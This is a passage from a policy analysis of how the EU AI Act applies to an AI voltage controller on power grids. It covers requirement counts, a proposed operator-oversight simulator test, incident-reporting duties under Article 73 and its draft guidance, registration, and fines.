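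Schnitzer and colleagues give an idea of how much of the Act a document check could cover. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, mostly by following the numbered points and words such as "shall". Four specialists in AI engineering and research then judged whether each requirement mainly addressed an AI-specific risk, a management process or a document.

| | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
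|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Article 14 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Articles 9–15 | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

An assessor can check most of Article 13 by reading the instructions for use. Its two AI-specific requirements concern the circumstances in which the system may create risks, and the limitations that could lead to misuse or over-reliance. Most of Article 14's requirements concern people and their interaction with the system, so an assessor cannot use documents to check, for example, whether an operator notices a fault.

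The counts should be read with some caution. The four raters worked for the same institution, and they agreed least on which requirements were AI-specific. Their agreement on that question was 0.61, and only 0.46 for one pair, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A lawyer might have sorted the articles differently. The counts also ignore importance. For example, the rule that three tap steps without effect suggest a broken sensor would count as documentation, even though it could be the most useful line in the manual.

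Schnitzer and colleagues also found that the AI-specific requirements do not explicitly mention distribution shift, in which a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training data. The general duty to manage foreseeable risks still covers it, but an assessor who worked only from the explicit requirements might never check how the voltage controller behaves when two lines are out.

### A test for the voltage controller

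A better test would put real operators in a training simulator of their own grid, with the controller's actual software and their normal screens. They would work ordinary shifts, with telephone calls and unrelated alarms, while the test team injected faults without warning. The first deadline below follows from the earlier calculation, and the rest are invented.

| Injected condition | Correct response | Deadline |
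|---|---|---|
| A sensor sticks at 0.94 while the true voltage is 1.00 | Lock the tap by hand | Before the fifth tap step |
| Two lines trip and voltage falls | Switch off the controller and disconnect reactors | Before any voltage drops below 0.95 |
| A neighbour's regulator reverses every tap step | Lock the tap and call the other control room | 15 minutes |
| The controller has nearly used up its taps and reactors | Arrange support from a power station | Two hours before the evening peak |
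| No fault | Leave the controller on | – |

For each run, the team would record whether and how quickly the operator noticed, how long the operator took to complete the correct action, and the true voltage at that moment. In the first case, the fallback regulators should rely on the same broken sensor. An operator who presses the off switch and does nothing more would then fail, even though the switch worked.

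The test needs runs without a fault because an operator who stopped the controller whenever anything looked unusual would otherwise get a perfect score. Most of the hours should also be uneventful, because one fault every third shift is closer to real operation than one every twenty minutes.

The team should also run the same faults on the grid without the AI controller, where those faults still apply. If operators catch a stuck sensor in two minutes without the controller but need six with it, the controller has made oversight worse.

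Such a test is expensive. Twenty operators working three eight-hour shifts each would spend 480 hours in the simulator while colleagues covered their normal duties, and the company would also pay for simulator staff and analysts. The provider has to show that the design allows oversight, but the operators work for its customers, so it would need a first customer willing to lend staff before the product is on the market.

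Small samples limit what such a test can show. If all 20 operators catch a fault, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 15 per cent of similar operators would miss it, by the same statistical rule that applies to years without failure. If one of the 20 misses it, that figure rises to about 22 per cent. To show a miss rate below 5 per cent, the company would need to test 60 operators with no misses, but many network companies employ fewer. Retesting the same people does not help, because operators who have seen the fault once are much more likely to recognise it.

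The Act also does not set a passing score. A 15 per cent miss rate might be acceptable for the stuck sensor if a separate device blocks the controller after two tap steps that have no effect. The same rate would be alarming if nothing else could stop the fault from causing a blackout. The pass mark should therefore depend on the harm and on the remaining protection, and the company should write it down before the test so that nobody can fit it to the results.

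Because the controller is retrained every March, the test may need to be repeated. One affordable compromise would be to replay the faults each spring on the software alone, and to bring the operators back only if they would notice a change in the controller's behavior. Several smaller companies could share a test if they used the same product and similar screens. The results would carry over imperfectly, but they would be much better than a signed statement that staff have received training.

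### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how a deployed system performs throughout its life, to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, this includes interaction with other AI systems, which would cover two controllers correcting each other across a border. Network companies hold the records of overrides and stops, so a provider should arrange in the sales contract to receive them.

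Serious incidents must be reported to the market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a general limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

The two-day reporting deadline for disruption to critical infrastructure applies only if the disruption is "irreversible", which rules out most blackouts. The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) include contaminated water and a substation that would take years to replace. Spain restored power within 16 hours of its 2025 blackout, so a similar blackout caused by an AI controller would probably not trigger the two-day deadline. The controller's provider might still have to report within 10 days if someone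 died, or within 15 days if there was a serious injury or serious damage to property.

The draft also removes most of the remaining reporting duty. Article 73(9) limits reporting to violations of fundamental-rights law where the provider is already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission counts the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity among these laws, and concludes that providers of infrastructure AI need to report only violations of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* interprets the draft the same way. In one of the Commission's examples of a case that providers would still have to report, an AI system cuts off power mainly in poor districts because it uses a proxy for household income, whereas the provider would not have to tell the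 AI authority if the system cut off rich and poor districts alike.

This reading seems to stretch the article. The exception depends on the provider's own reporting duties, and the two directives mostly bind network companies. A grid company that built its own controller would qualify. A software firm that sold one might not be subject to either directive, in which case the exception as worded would not cover it. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the draft's earlier paragraphs, which explain when a disruption reported under NIS2 should count as a serious incident under the AI Act too.

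The Commission's position avoids duplicate reports, and the other reporting deadlines are tight. Both directives require a first notice within 24 hours, and NIS2 also requires a fuller one within 72 hours. But those reports go to authorities responsible for resilience or cybersecurity. Unless those authorities pass the reports on, the authority that could order a change to the controller may not learn that a controller was involved, and the Commission would have little evidence for deciding whether self-assessment works.

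The draft also excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors" by users, which matters for oversight. After a blackout, a provider could argue that the incident was not reportable because the operator should have pressed the off switch sooner. The experiments on takeover make this a weak argument, since a slow response is a highly predictable error after months of passive monitoring. The final guidance should rule it out.

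Article 73 does not cover near misses, in which an operator intervenes just in time to prevent a serious incident, although these cases would show better than most how well oversight works. The resilience directive also covers incidents that could have caused significant disruption, so some near misses may be reported to an authority under that directive.

When a report is due, the provider must investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, for example by retraining the voltage controller and overwriting the old version. The Commission's draft guidance gives the network company 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the company takes over the provider's duties. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025 but still seems to be a draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, was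 describing a "proposed" reporting template after the Omnibus had moved the start of the duty to December 2027.

### Registration, rights assessments and fines

Providers must enter most high-risk systems on the Annex III list in a public EU database, but under Article 49(5) they register infrastructure systems only at national level. A public list of which grid runs which controller would help an attacker. Without one, however, a network company cannot look up where else a product is in use and ask the operators there how it behaves. The authorities in two countries might also fail to notice that they are dealing with the same fault.

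Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private providers of public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but it exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. A grid company therefore does not have to consider beforehand whether its AI controller might discriminate between districts. Under the Commission's draft on incidents, however, such discrimination is one of the few failures that the provider would have to report afterwards.

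Article 99 caps fines for breaches of a provider's or deployer's main duties at 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A network company with a turnover of 2 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a software firm with a turnover of 20 million euros could be fined at most 600,000. That is much less than the damage a failed grid controller could cause, although the firm might also have to withdraw its product.

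Each member state decides whether and how much its authorities can fine public bodies. A city-owned water company that leaves its operators with a broken stop button might therefore face a large fine in one country and none in another.
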